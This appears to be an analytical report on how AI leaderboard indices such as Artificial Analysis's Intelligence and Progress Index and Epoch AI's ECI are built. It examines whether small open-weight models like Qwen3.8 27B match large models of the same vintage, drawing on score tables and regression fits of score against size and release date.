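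Benchmarks have unequal influence in this method, even though no one sets their weights by hand. Under the formula and Epoch's assumptions about noise, a benchmark's influence on a model's estimate is roughly proportional to the square of its slope-to-noise ratio, and is greatest when the model scores near 50%. If WeirdML and ARC-AGI were equally noisy, ARC-AGI would have about seven times as much influence as WeirdML on the estimate for a model scoring 50% on both. The capability estimate also depends on the choice of benchmarks, and leans towards coding if the collection has many coding tests and few tests of factual recall.

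Artificial Analysis launched its own IRT estimate, the Progress Index, with v5.0. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate of general capability across the company's evaluations. Artificial Analysis presents it as one scale that stays consistent over time, without breaks between versions, so that people can compare models released years apart. The charts show each model at its highest-scoring reasoning effort, so they are suited to comparing best performance but not performance at equal cost.

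Of the two IRT indices, the Progress Index uses tests that Artificial Analysis ran, while the ECI combines Epoch AI's own tests with results from elsewhere. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the research behind the ECI, acknowledges that the outside results generally don't use the same software setup for every model. The broad collection makes the ECI less dependent on one company's choice of tests, but it adds differences in settings like those described in the previous section.

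### Ratings from pairwise votes

Preference arenas use no answer key at all. A visitor to the website enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then looks for the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most likely. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement, classes the two standard methods for this, Elo and Bradley–Terry, as paired comparison systems. On the usual scale, the probability that voters prefer model A to model B is:

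P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, with an opponent in place of a benchmark. A lead of 100 points means A should win about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 200 means 76%.

An arena rating measures how much voters like a model's answers to the prompts they enter. A voter who can't check a claim may choose a clear, confident answer that is wrong. If most prompts are easy for both models, the votes depend largely on tone, length and layout, which a developer can improve in post-training without making the model larger. A small model can therefore match a large one in an arena and fall well behind it on hard tasks.

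AA-Briefcase, one part of the Intelligence Index, uses the same mathematics. AI judges choose between two pieces of work on the quality of their analysis and presentation. To limit bias towards a judge's own model family, Artificial Analysis draws each judge from a panel of three models from different developers. It also adjusts for differences in the judges' reliability when it fits the ratings. Unlike arena voters, these judges see fixed tasks. The final rating also includes pass-or-fail checks of the work.

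### Whether one number can describe a model

The ECI formula gives each model a single capability value, so a model expected to beat another on one benchmark is expected to beat it on all of them. Alibaba's results in the previous section don't fit this prediction. Qwen3.6-27B scored 6.8 points higher than the older 397B model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 but 11 points lower on SimpleVQA.

Ho and colleagues accept that the assumption is false but use it because it is simple. They fitted an earlier version of the method to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and checked how well one number per model predicted the actual scores. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, a test with images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini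 models did better. Ho and colleagues treat this pattern in the errors as weak evidence that the developers of Claude and Gemini optimise for different things.

A weighted average doesn't assume that there is only one ability, but it hides the same differences. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on v4.3, but Artificial Analysis found that the Claude model was better on AA-Briefcase and SciCode and the GPT model on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA. Raschka's (2026) gallery of model designs lists the four category scores next to each total where they are available. Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0 on v5.0, with scores of 40.6 in Knowledge Work, 18.9 in Coding, 13.0 in Science and 31.7 in General.

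For small models, the most important difference that the total hides is probably in factual recall. The parts of v5.0 that measure it most directly are accuracy on AA-Omniscience and the knowledge half of HLE-Diamond, which together make up 15% of the index. A small model that scores 20 points below a large one on both loses 3 index points, but it can make up the loss by scoring 12 points higher on the two coding tests. The totals are then equal, although the small model is far worse for someone who needs it to recall facts from memory.

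Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and researchers often take this as evidence of a general ability, as psychologists do with human test scores. But models differ in parameter count, which has no equivalent in human test takers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) suggests that because larger models do better on nearly everything, a statistical search for one common factor may mostly find model size.

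Kearns tested this on results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. A standard factor model, which uses only the scores, produced a dominant factor that appeared to be a proxy for the language model's size. Kearns then built a second factor model in which size influences several abilities and those abilities influence the scores, with some measurement error. The second model fitted the data better, had no dominant factor, and predicted results on unseen benchmarks more accurately than an approach based on scaling laws.

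Neither the Intelligence Index nor the ECI uses parameter counts, so neither gives large models extra credit. But a small model and a large one with the same total may have different abilities. Among models made in similar ways, size raises most scores together, so one number describes the result well. A small model that matches a large one's total must have made up for its size in some other way, such as better data or more post-training on coding, which need not improve every ability equally. The single number is therefore least reliable for comparing small models with large ones, as this question requires. Kearns's evidence comes from subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language and reasoning problems, so it may not apply fully to the agent tasks that now dominate the Intelligence Index.

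An alternative to a single index number is a profile of separate scores. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* uses a method called ADeLe to rate models on 18 scales. It found steady progress on every dimension it could observe, which suggests that one number can describe the general trend even if it can't describe a particular model. The evaluations cover only text, with no agent tasks, and the questions are too easy to measure the strongest models well.

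An index is still useful. Kearns points out that combining many tests reduces the effect of wrong answer keys, leaked questions and other faults in any one of them. An index can also predict results outside its own set of tests. Ho and colleagues' capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. One of those benchmarks, FrontierMath, reached 97%, but with only about ten models.

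Rankings are also more robust than the distances between models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a quality index from 4,605 benchmark scores to measure how fast AI prices were falling. Some benchmarks showed signs of contamination, meaning that test material may have been in the training data. Leaving them out hardly changed the ranking of the models (0.998 agreement), but it changed the spacing between them enough to shift the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, when the main estimate was a fall of 0.73. A claim that a small model is within two points of a large one depends on that spacing, so it needs more support than a claim about which of two distant models is better.

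## What the leaderboards show for models of the same vintage

From August 2025 to November 2026, the best small open-weight models scored about as high as some large models released around the same time, but lower than the best large models. On the Intelligence Index, the best small model was 8 points behind the best large one in February, April and August 2026. The comparisons below use Artificial Analysis's size classes, in which small models have 4 to 40 billion parameters, medium ones 40 to 150 billion, and large ones more than 150 billion.

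### August 2025: gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025. The table compares them with two larger open-weight models from the previous ten weeks. A dash means no score was available.

| Model | Released (2025) | Total / active parameters | Index as of August 2025 | Index v4.0, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 August | 21B / 3.6B | – | about 24 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August | 117B / 5.1B | below 59 | – |
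| Qwen3-235B 2507 | 25 July | 235B / 22B | 64 | 29–30 |
| DeepSeek R1 0528 | 28 May | 671B / 37B | 59 | – |

Willison (2025) quoted Artificial Analysis as saying that gpt-oss-120b scored below both rivals but was much smaller than either. The smaller gpt-oss-20b can be compared with Qwen3-235B only on v4.0, which Artificial Analysis introduced five months later and also applied to older models. On v4.0, gpt-oss-20b scored 5 or 6 points below Qwen3-235B, which has 11 times as many parameters and was released 11 days earlier.

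Of the two large models, DeepSeek R1 scored 5 points lower than Qwen3-235B despite having almost three times as many parameters, though it was also two months older.

### February to April 2026

Artificial Analysis tested many more open-weight models in early 2026, all on v4.0. The scores below, read between February and April, are for each model with reasoning turned on.

| Model | Released (2026) | Total / active parameters | Index v4.0 |
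|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January | 1T / 32B | 47 |
| GLM-5 | 11 February | 744B / 40B | 50 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 16 February | 397B / 17B | 45 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | February | 122B / 10B | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 February | 35B / 3B | 37 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | February | 27B (dense) | 42 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 April | 31B (dense) | 39 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 2 April | 26B / 4B | 31 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April | 744B / 40B | 51 |
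| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 1T / 32B | 54 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 22 April | 27B (dense) | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24 April | 284B / 13B | 47 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April | 1.6T / 49B | 52 |

The Qwen3.5 family gives the best-controlled comparison. Qwen3.5-397B has 15 times as many total parameters as the 27B and scored 3 points higher, 45 to 42. The 122B also scored 42. The three MoE models scored in order of size, but the dense 27B outscored the smallest of them, which scored 37, despite having fewer total parameters. The 27B uses more parameters for each token than any of the other three.

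The table has no large open-weight model from the Gemma 4 family. Gemma 4 31B scored 3 points below Qwen3.5-27B and 12 below GLM-5.1, which came out five days after it. In April, Artificial Analysis announced that models under 32 billion parameters had reached the level of GPT-5. At the time, it listed GLM-5.1 as the best open-weight model, with a score of 51. Qwen3.5-27B scored 9 points below GLM-5.1 and 8 below GLM-5, the rival released closest to it.

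By the end of April, scores had risen in both classes, to 46 for Qwen3.6-27B and 54 for Kimi K2.6, so the gap was again 8 points. But two days after Alibaba released Qwen3.6-27B, DeepSeek released V4 Flash, which has ten times as many parameters and scored only one point higher, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). V4 Pro, which DeepSeek released the same day, scored 5 points higher than V4 Flash.

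### The August 2026 claim

On 17 August 2026, Willison correctly reported that Qwen3.8 27B was one point behind two much larger open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813. But three other large models released within a month of the 27B scored 6 to 8 points higher. The table gives the August scores and the same models' later scores on harder versions of the index.

| Model | Released (2026) | Total / active parameters | v4.1.1, August | v4.3, September | v5.0.x, November to December |
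|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 2.8T / 104B | 60 | at least 42 | no score at full effort |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 753B / 40B | 60 | at least 42 | 32 |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T | 12 August | 2.4T / 95B | 58 | 40 | no score |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 753B / 40B | 53 | – | no score |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | August | 1.6T / 49B | 53 | 36 | 23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 31 July | 284B / 13B | 52 | – | – |
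| **Qwen3.8 27B** | 14 August | 27B (dense) | 52 | – | 20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August | 320B / 18B | – | 42 | 28 |

The score of 58 belongs to Qwen3.8-Max, the version of the 2.4-trillion-parameter model that Alibaba runs on its own servers. The downloadable version accepts only text and has a shorter context window, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, so its score on v4.1.1 might have been slightly different.

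Sources also disagree about when GLM-5.3 launched. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3* gives 18 August, while *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives 14 August, the day Alibaba released the 27B. The earlier date is more likely, because *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president linked to the launch page in a post on 17 August. Z.ai planned to withhold the weights for about two weeks while partners tested the model's hacking abilities, so GLM-5.3 was not yet open-weight when Willison wrote. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 2.4T already were.

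#### What a fixed rule would have shown

The rule suggested earlier was to compare the small model with every open-weight model that has more than 150 billion parameters and was released within a month of it. For Qwen3.8 27B, that rules out GLM-5.2, which was released 59 days earlier. Five of the qualifying models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8 2.4T and the two DeepSeek models, had a median score of 58. GLM-5.3-Flash also qualifies but has no August score in the table. Qwen3.8 27B was 6 points below the median, level with the weakest of the five and one point behind the next weakest.

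The margin of error for v5.0 was about 2.2 points either way. If v4.1.1 was similarly precise, Qwen3.8 27B was between 3.2 points behind DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1.2 points ahead of it. That would make the small model non-inferior with a margin of 4 points, but not with a margin of 3. On the same assumption, it was between 5.8 and 10.2 points behind GLM-5.3.

Scores also changed between leaderboard versions by as much as the claimed gap. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored GLM-5.2 at 51 and Kimi K3 at 57 in July, then at 53 and 60 by mid-August. Neither model had a new release in between, but Artificial Analysis had released its v4.1.1 patch.

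The 27B ranked fifth at best among all open-weight models, behind Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, though *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* went further than Willison's report and ranked it third. A commenter in anana_'s forum thread, *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis*, checked the rankings by size class and found that the 27B beat every medium model and tied with DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, which was fifth among the large models.

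#### Whether users noticed the same thing

One user in the thread compared two models outside the index, on a private test with three stages: criticise a plan for a software extension, research alternatives, then write the extension. Qwen3.8 27B understood the request better than DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 and did better research, while the DeepSeek model was faster and did well when the instructions were precise. The user called it a tie. Another commenter thought the small model was much worse than others with similar scores, and blamed the index.

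These are a few people's impressions, and they didn't all run the same model. People who run models at home usually quantise them, storing each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. The user with the private test found that a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.8 27B generated two to three times as much reasoning as an 8-bit copy and made more mistakes along the way, though its final work was of similar quality. A leaderboard score may not apply to a heavily quantised copy on a laptop.

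### The same models on version 5.0

Artificial Analysis listed Qwen3.8 27B with a score of 20 on v5.0.2 when read on 29 November. *DeepSeek*, also from Artificial Analysis, lists V4 Pro 0813 with a score of 23 on v5.0.1. The gap between the two models has grown from 1 point to 3, although nearly every model scores lower on the new scale.

The scores come from slightly different versions, but that probably doesn't explain the gap. The listed tests are the same except that v5.0.2 uses Terminal-Bench 4.1 and v5.0.1 uses 4.0. Terminal-Bench has a weight of 10%, and the gap is at least 2 points after allowing for rounding, so the switch would have to change a model's Terminal-Bench result by at least 20 percentage points to close it. With a margin of error of 2.2 points, DeepSeek V4 Pro is now probably ahead, though not by much.

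The gap to GLM-5.3 also grew, from 8 points to 12. Of the three models with totals on both scales, Qwen3.8 27B lost the most, falling 32 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell 30 and GLM-5.3 fell 28. Harder tests may have revealed a difference that the old ones were too easy to detect, but the totals are also consistent with Alibaba having prepared the 27B particularly well for the kinds of task in the old index.

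#### GLM-5.2

Whether the tie with GLM-5.2 survived is harder to tell, because Artificial Analysis has marked the model as deprecated and published no v5 total for it. But Artificial Analysis has run GLM-5.2 on six of the nine tests, which carry 60% of the weight. Using the formula from the previous section, those results contribute 15.1 points to a total:

| Test | Weight | GLM-5.2's contribution |
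|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 5.4 |
| AA-Omniscience (both parts) | 15% | 5.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1.8 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 1.4 |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | 0.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt | 40% | unknown |

GLM-5.2 would need to average about 12% on the three missing tests to reach 20, which seems possible. Mistral Large 4 averaged 13% on the two science tests among them, according to Raschka, but it is a stronger model overall, with a total of 26. So GLM-5.2 could be slightly above or below Qwen3.8 27B, and the two may well still be tied, as they were in August. The calculation uses the AA-Briefcase rating published in December, which can differ from the frozen rating used in official totals.

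GLM-5.2's results on Terminal-Bench show how much harder the new tests are. It solved 77.9% of the tasks in version 2.1 but only 1.0% in version 4.0 (about two successes in 198 attempts). The open-weight Qwen3.8 2.4T solved 11% of version 4.0, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*. GPT-6 Astra, a leading proprietary model, solved 59.1%.

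#### The 2.4-trillion-parameter sibling

Comparing Qwen3.8 27B with the open-weight Qwen3.8 2.4T would best show the effect of size, but Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B* gives no v5 total for the larger model. On v4.3, Artificial Analysis gave the larger model a score of 40, which was 4 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2 below GLM-5.3-Flash, which has less than a seventh as many parameters as Qwen3.8 2.4T.

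Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* lists a similarly named model at 34 on v5.0.2, 14 points above the 27B. Alibaba released this proprietary model in September and has not published its size. Unlike the downloadable 2.4T model, it accepts images. Some of the 14 points could come from the later training or from the image questions, so this comparison can't replace the missing one between the 2.4T model and the 27B.

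When Raschka updated a gallery of 110 model designs on 2 November, only 15 had a v5.0 total. Most claims about models released before October 2026 therefore can't be rechecked directly on the new scale.

#### The typical small and large model

Comparing class medians avoids having to choose particular large models. On v5.0.2, the median open-weight model scores 11 in the small class and 23 in the large class, according to the page for Qwen3.8 27B and Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash*. Qwen3.8 27B is 9 points above the median of its own class and 3 below the large-class median, so it is not typical of small models. Both classes mix models of different ages, so the 12-point gap between the medians does not show how small and large models released at the same time compare.

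### The Progress Index in November 2026

The Progress Index covers more of these models because it can estimate a model's capability without a result on every test. Artificial Analysis ranks open-weight models by size class in *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)* and *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*. The scores below are from version 1 and were read between 20 and 23 November.

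| Class | Model | Total / active parameters | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8T / 104B | 341 |
| Large | Tencent Hy4 | 774B / 50B | 327 |
| Large | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 552B / 16B | 324 |
| Large | GLM-5.3 | 753B / 40B | 323 |
| Large | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 180B / 6B | 320 |
| Large | GLM-5.3-Flash | 320B / 18B | 319 |
| Large | Qwen3.8 2.4T | 2.4T / 95B | 318 |
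| Medium | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 120B / 12B | 284 |
| Medium | Qwen3.5-122B | 125B / 10B | 261 |
| Medium | gpt-oss-120b | 117B / 5.1B | 240 |
| Small | Nanbeige4.3-33B | 33B | 306 |
| Small | Qwen3.8 27B | 27B (dense) | 303 |
| Small | K2 Horizon MoVA | 36B / 4B | 281 |
| Small | Gemma 4 31B | 31B (dense) | 254 |

On the Progress Index, Qwen3.8 2.4T scores 318, 15 points more than Qwen3.8 27B, with 89 times as many total parameters. Models with scores on both indices allow a rough conversion of that gap to v5.0.2 points. GLM-5.3-Flash has 319 on the Progress Index and 28 on v5.0.2, while Qwen3.8 27B has 303 and 20. Linear interpolation between them gives Qwen3.8 2.4T about 27 or 28 on v5.0.2. That would put it 7 or 8 points ahead of Qwen3.8 27B, compared with 6 in August. This is only an estimate, since the relationship between the two indices may not be linear.

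Z.ai's models are much closer to each other. GLM-5.3 has more than twice as many parameters as GLM-5.3-Flash and leads it by 4 points. Size also explains little of the order within the large class. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with 180 billion parameters, scores 2 points higher than the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen. But this part of the ranking includes only the strongest large models, and adding those that did badly could make the relationship between size and score look stronger or weaker.

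Few small models come close to these scores. After Nanbeige4.3-33B and Qwen3.8 27B, the next-best small model scores 281. At least 11 large models score 318 or more, which puts them at least 12 points above the best small one. There have been more attempts at small models, which should favor the small class, but none matches the leading group.

The rankings mix models released at different times. Moonshot AI replaced Kimi K3, from July, with Kimi K3.1 Pro, so K3.1 Pro's 35-point lead over the best small model partly reflects recent progress. Among models from August, the best large model, GLM-5.3, scores 323, which is 20 points more than the best small model, Qwen3.8 27B, at 303.

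#### Why medium models score lower than small ones

The best medium model scores 284, 22 points below the best small one, so parameter count is not all that matters. The gap is not evidence that adding parameters makes models worse, because the medium class contains older models. Its top twelve entries include gpt-oss-120b from August 2025 and Qwen3.5-122B from February 2026. None of Alibaba's models in that top twelve are from the Qwen3.8 generation, which produced the company's strongest small model. When Alibaba released both sizes in one generation, in February, the 122B and the 27B tied.

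Most of the leading medium models also use few parameters per token. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, for example, has 12 billion active parameters, fewer than half as many as Qwen3.8 27B, a dense model classed as small.

Whether the best medium model beats the best small one also depends on the arbitrary size limit between medium and large models. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 180 billion parameters, just above the limit of 150 billion. If Artificial Analysis had set the limit at 200 billion, this model would be the best in the medium class, with a score of 320, and would put that class 14 points ahead of the small class instead of behind it.

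### The same vintages on Epoch AI's index

An index from a different organisation could show whether these gaps depend on Artificial Analysis's choice of tests. The available data from Epoch AI stop before August 2026, so they omit Qwen3.8 27B and the other models from that month. Epoch AI lists Gemma 4 31B without a score. Its Qwen3.5 entries are for Flash and Plus, the versions Alibaba hosts, which Epoch AI identifies with the 35B and 397B models. Plus adds built-in tools and a longer context window, so it may not perform exactly like the downloadable model.

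| Model | Total parameters | Intelligence Index v4.0 | ECI | 90% interval for ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117B | – | 140.6 | 135.5–146.6 |
| Qwen3-235B 2507 | 235B | 29–30 | 145.0 | 141.9–151.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B (hosted) | 35B | 37 | 144.1 | 140.9–149.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (hosted) | 397B | 45 | 147.0 | 143.8–152.4 |
| GLM-5 | 744B | 50 | 146.5 | 143.8–152.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1T | 47 | 148.4 | 145.5–154.7 |
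| GLM-5.1 | 744B | 51 | 150.7 | 147.3–156.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6T | 52 | 149.7 | 146.9–156.9 |

The larger models also lead on the ECI, but the gaps look different. On v4.0, Qwen3.5-35B was 13 points behind GLM-5, as far as an average model was behind the leader at the time. On the ECI it is 2.4 points behind, about half the gap that Epoch AI equated with doubling the length of task a model can complete. About two-thirds of each model's interval overlaps with the other's.

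Part of the disagreement between the two indexes is about GLM-5 rather than small models. GLM-5 led Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K2.5 on v4.0 but trails both on the ECI, so using it as the large model for comparison gives a big gap on v4.0 and almost none on the ECI. GLM-5.1 is a more consistent choice because it ranks high on both, and the small Qwen model is 6.5 ECI points behind it.

For the summer models, the ECI allows comparisons only among large ones. GLM-5.2 scores 152.7 and the April version of DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.7, again with overlapping intervals. Epoch AI's data therefore can't be used to confirm or refute the August claim about Qwen3.8 27B.

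### Large gains without any change in size

The leaderboards show only that a few small models nearly tie with some large models of the same vintage and are well behind the best. They don't show why. Raschka warns that training data, post-training, reasoning settings and tool use can all affect a score alongside a model's design. Distillation may also have helped Qwen3.8 27B, which *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes as a distilled descendant of its larger sibling.

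How much these other factors can matter is clear from models that improved while their size stayed the same.

| Total parameters | Older model | Newer model | Gain | Index version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B | Qwen3.6-27B (April), 38 | Qwen3.8 27B (August), 52 | 14 | v4.1.1 |
| 284B | DeepSeek V4 Flash (April), 40 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (July), 50 | 10 | v4.1 |
| 753B | GLM-5.2 (June), 53 | GLM-5.3 (August), 60 | 7 | v4.1.1 |

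Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 further, keeping the same architecture and size. Two months of this work raised the score by 7 points, almost as much as the 8 points by which Qwen3.8 27B trails GLM-5.3. The August tie between Qwen3.8 27B and GLM-5.2 therefore came from comparing a new small model with a large one that was two months old.

The same effect appears within DeepSeek's V4 family, where the lead changed hands twice in a month while both models kept the same number of parameters. The April release of V4 Pro led the April release of the much smaller V4 Flash by 4 points on v4.1. DeepSeek then updated only Flash, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 31 July that the new version, V4 Flash 0731, had the same architecture as its predecessor but scored 10 points higher, putting it 6 ahead of V4 Pro. Two weeks later DeepSeek updated V4 Pro, which retook the lead by one point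 on v4.1.1.

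## Estimating the effect of size across many models

The result of comparing two models can depend on which one the developer updated last, as it did for DeepSeek's V4 Flash and V4 Pro. A regression reduces this problem by estimating the effects of size, release date and developer from many models.

### The equation

score = a + b × log₁₀(N) + c × t + d + e

N is the number of parameters and t is the release date in months. The constant a sets the overall level, d is a separate constant for each developer, and e is what the other terms don't explain for a particular model. The equation uses the logarithm of N because scaling laws suggest that multiplying a model's size by the same factor gives about the same gain, so going from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters helps about as much as going from 100 billion to a trillion.

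The coefficient b is how many points a tenfold increase in parameters adds, for models released by the same developer in the same month. Similarly, c is how many points a month of progress adds at a fixed size. The constant d is how far one developer's models score above or below another's at the same size and date. Because each developer has its own constant, b depends only on differences between models from the same developer. A developer with a single model adds nothing to the estimate, since its constant can fit that model exactly.

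Treating the effect of time as linear is a reasonable simplification. Ho and colleagues estimated models' capabilities without using dates and found that those of the best models rose roughly linearly over time.

Leaving out the date distorts b whenever size and date are related. The error equals c times the number of months by which models ten times as large are newer, on average. If progress adds 2 points a month and models ten times as large are on average 3 months newer, b comes out 6 points too high.

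Plotting scores against size and date separately doesn't separate their effects. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested models on questions from cybersecurity certification exams. One chart shows that larger open-weight models generally scored higher, and another shows that newer models did. But the largest models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3, were also fairly new, so the size chart includes some of the effect of date. Qwen3 14B nearly matched Llama 3.1 405B, which was about nine months older.

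### A fit to ten models

The table applies the equation to ten reasoning models on version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, using the scores that Artificial Analysis published on 13 April 2026. The date and size of GLM-4.7-Flash come from *LLM Timeline*. The sample leaves out developers with only one model, NVIDIA's two models (which are the same size) and Gemma 3, which is not a reasoning model.

| Developer | Model | Total parameters | Release month | Score | Fitted score | Difference |
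|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B | 235B | April 2025 | 20 | 20.8 | −0.8 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B 2507 | 235B | July 2025 | 30 | 28.2 | +1.8 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | February 2026 | 42 | 38.0 | +4.0 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5-35B | 35B | February 2026 | 37 | 38.9 | −1.9 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5-122B | 122B | February 2026 | 42 | 43.1 | −1.1 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5-397B | 397B | February 2026 | 45 | 47.0 | −2.0 |
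| Google | Gemma 4 26B | 26B | April 2026 | 31 | 34.7 | −3.7 |
| Google | Gemma 4 31B | 31B | April 2026 | 39 | 35.3 | +3.7 |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.7-Flash | 30B | January 2026 | 30 | 31.5 | −1.5 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 744B | April 2026 | 51 | 49.5 | +1.5 |

Ordinary least squares gives b = 7.7 and c = 2.4. A tenfold increase in parameters therefore adds 7.7 points, about as much as three months of progress. Google's constant is 8.1 points below Alibaba's and Z.ai's is 4.5 points below, but with so few models neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero.

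The estimate of b is also very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 14.0 points, while the interval for c runs from 1.6 to 3.3. Dropping Z.ai's two models lowers b to 5.1. The data therefore suggest that size helps, but the estimate is too imprecise to show how much.

Without the date term, b falls from 7.7 to 4.2. Ignoring dates here understates the effect of size, the opposite of the usual bias, because Alibaba's two oldest models have low scores but are among its largest.

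Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, the only dense models in the table, exceeded their predicted scores by the most. The equation predicts a gap of 9 points between a 27B and a 397B model from the same developer and month. The actual gap in the Qwen3.5 family was 3 points, because the 27B scored 4 points above its prediction and the 397B scored 2 below.

### Why lists of top models mislead

Leaderboard pages often show only the best models in each size class, and a regression on such a list can greatly underestimate the effect of size. Suppose that scores vary normally around a line that rises 10 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, and that a website lists only models above a fixed score. At a size where half the models qualify, the average score of the listed models rises by only 3.6 points per tenfold increase. At a size where one in ten qualifies, it rises by 1.7. The slope is smaller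 among listed models because small models must be unusually good for their size to make the list.

Combining lists with different cut-offs can cause the opposite error. Artificial Analysis's Progress Index pages for the three size classes each show only the top twelve entries. The table below shows fits of the score to log₁₀(N) alone, since the pages give no release dates. The fits use each model's score at its best setting, taken from copies of the pages from 20 to 23 November 2026.

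| List | Models | Estimated points per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 8 | 10.5 |
| Medium | 11 | 120 |
| Large | 11 | 10.4 |
| Large, without Kimi K3.1 Pro | 10 | 0.5 |
| All three lists | 30 | 39 |

One model produces nearly all of the apparent size effect in the large class. In the medium class, the estimate of 120 points per tenfold increase in size is implausibly large, since the best and worst of the 30 models are 120 points apart. Several of the smaller medium models, such as Qwen3 Next 80B, are from older generations, so the estimated size effect includes the effect of release date.

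The combined estimate of 39 points looks more plausible but is probably still far too high. The large list goes no lower than 318, while the medium and small lists go down to 221 and 254, so the fit compares weak and strong smaller models with only the strongest large ones. For comparison, the 15-point gap between Qwen3.8 27B and Qwen3.8 2.4T, which Alibaba released within days of each other, is 7.7 points per tenfold increase in size. This matches b in the April fit only by coincidence, because the two indices use different scales.

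A better dataset would include every model in each class, however badly it scored, along with its release date. The studies below come closer to this.

### Dividing performance among scale, shared progress and developer

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) fits a similar equation to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It uses training computation instead of size, and three release periods instead of a monthly date. It also converts each MMLU-Pro score to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of correct to incorrect answers after correcting for guessing. Ten times the computation adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score from 50% to 69%, or from 20% to 36%.

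Mertens and colleagues then divided the variation in scores among the terms. Because the terms overlap, each term's share depends on the order in which the terms are added to the equation, so the researchers averaged the shares over all possible orders (a Shapley decomposition). Across all 809 models, training computation accounts for 32% of the variation, the developer for 14%, and progress shared by all developers for about 7%. The remaining 47% is specific to individual models. Among models from ten major developers, computation's share rises to 45%.

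Shared progress has a small share partly because the models differ so much in computation, with a model at the 95th percentile using 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. Shared progress between the first and last periods was still equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in computation. All of that gain occurred by the middle period, since the estimates for the middle and last periods are almost identical (0.70 and 0.69 on the log-odds scale).

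The unexplained share matters most when comparing two models. Among models from the major developers, after adjusting for developer, period and computation, a model at the 90th percentile uses its computation 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. A developer can therefore easily have a small model that did unusually well and a large one that did badly, so a tie between them is weak evidence about the effect of size in general.

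Mertens and colleagues found that scale matters more for the best models than for small ones that reach a modest score. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the MMLU-Pro score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Extra computation added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and differences between developers 0.3, while GPT-4.5's own inefficiency subtracted 1.3. To see how small models improved, they compared Google's Flan-UL2, which scored 16.6%, with NVIDIA's Minitron 4B, which scored 18.0% with a fiftieth of the computation. Shared progress and developer-specific methods made up for the reduced computation about equally.

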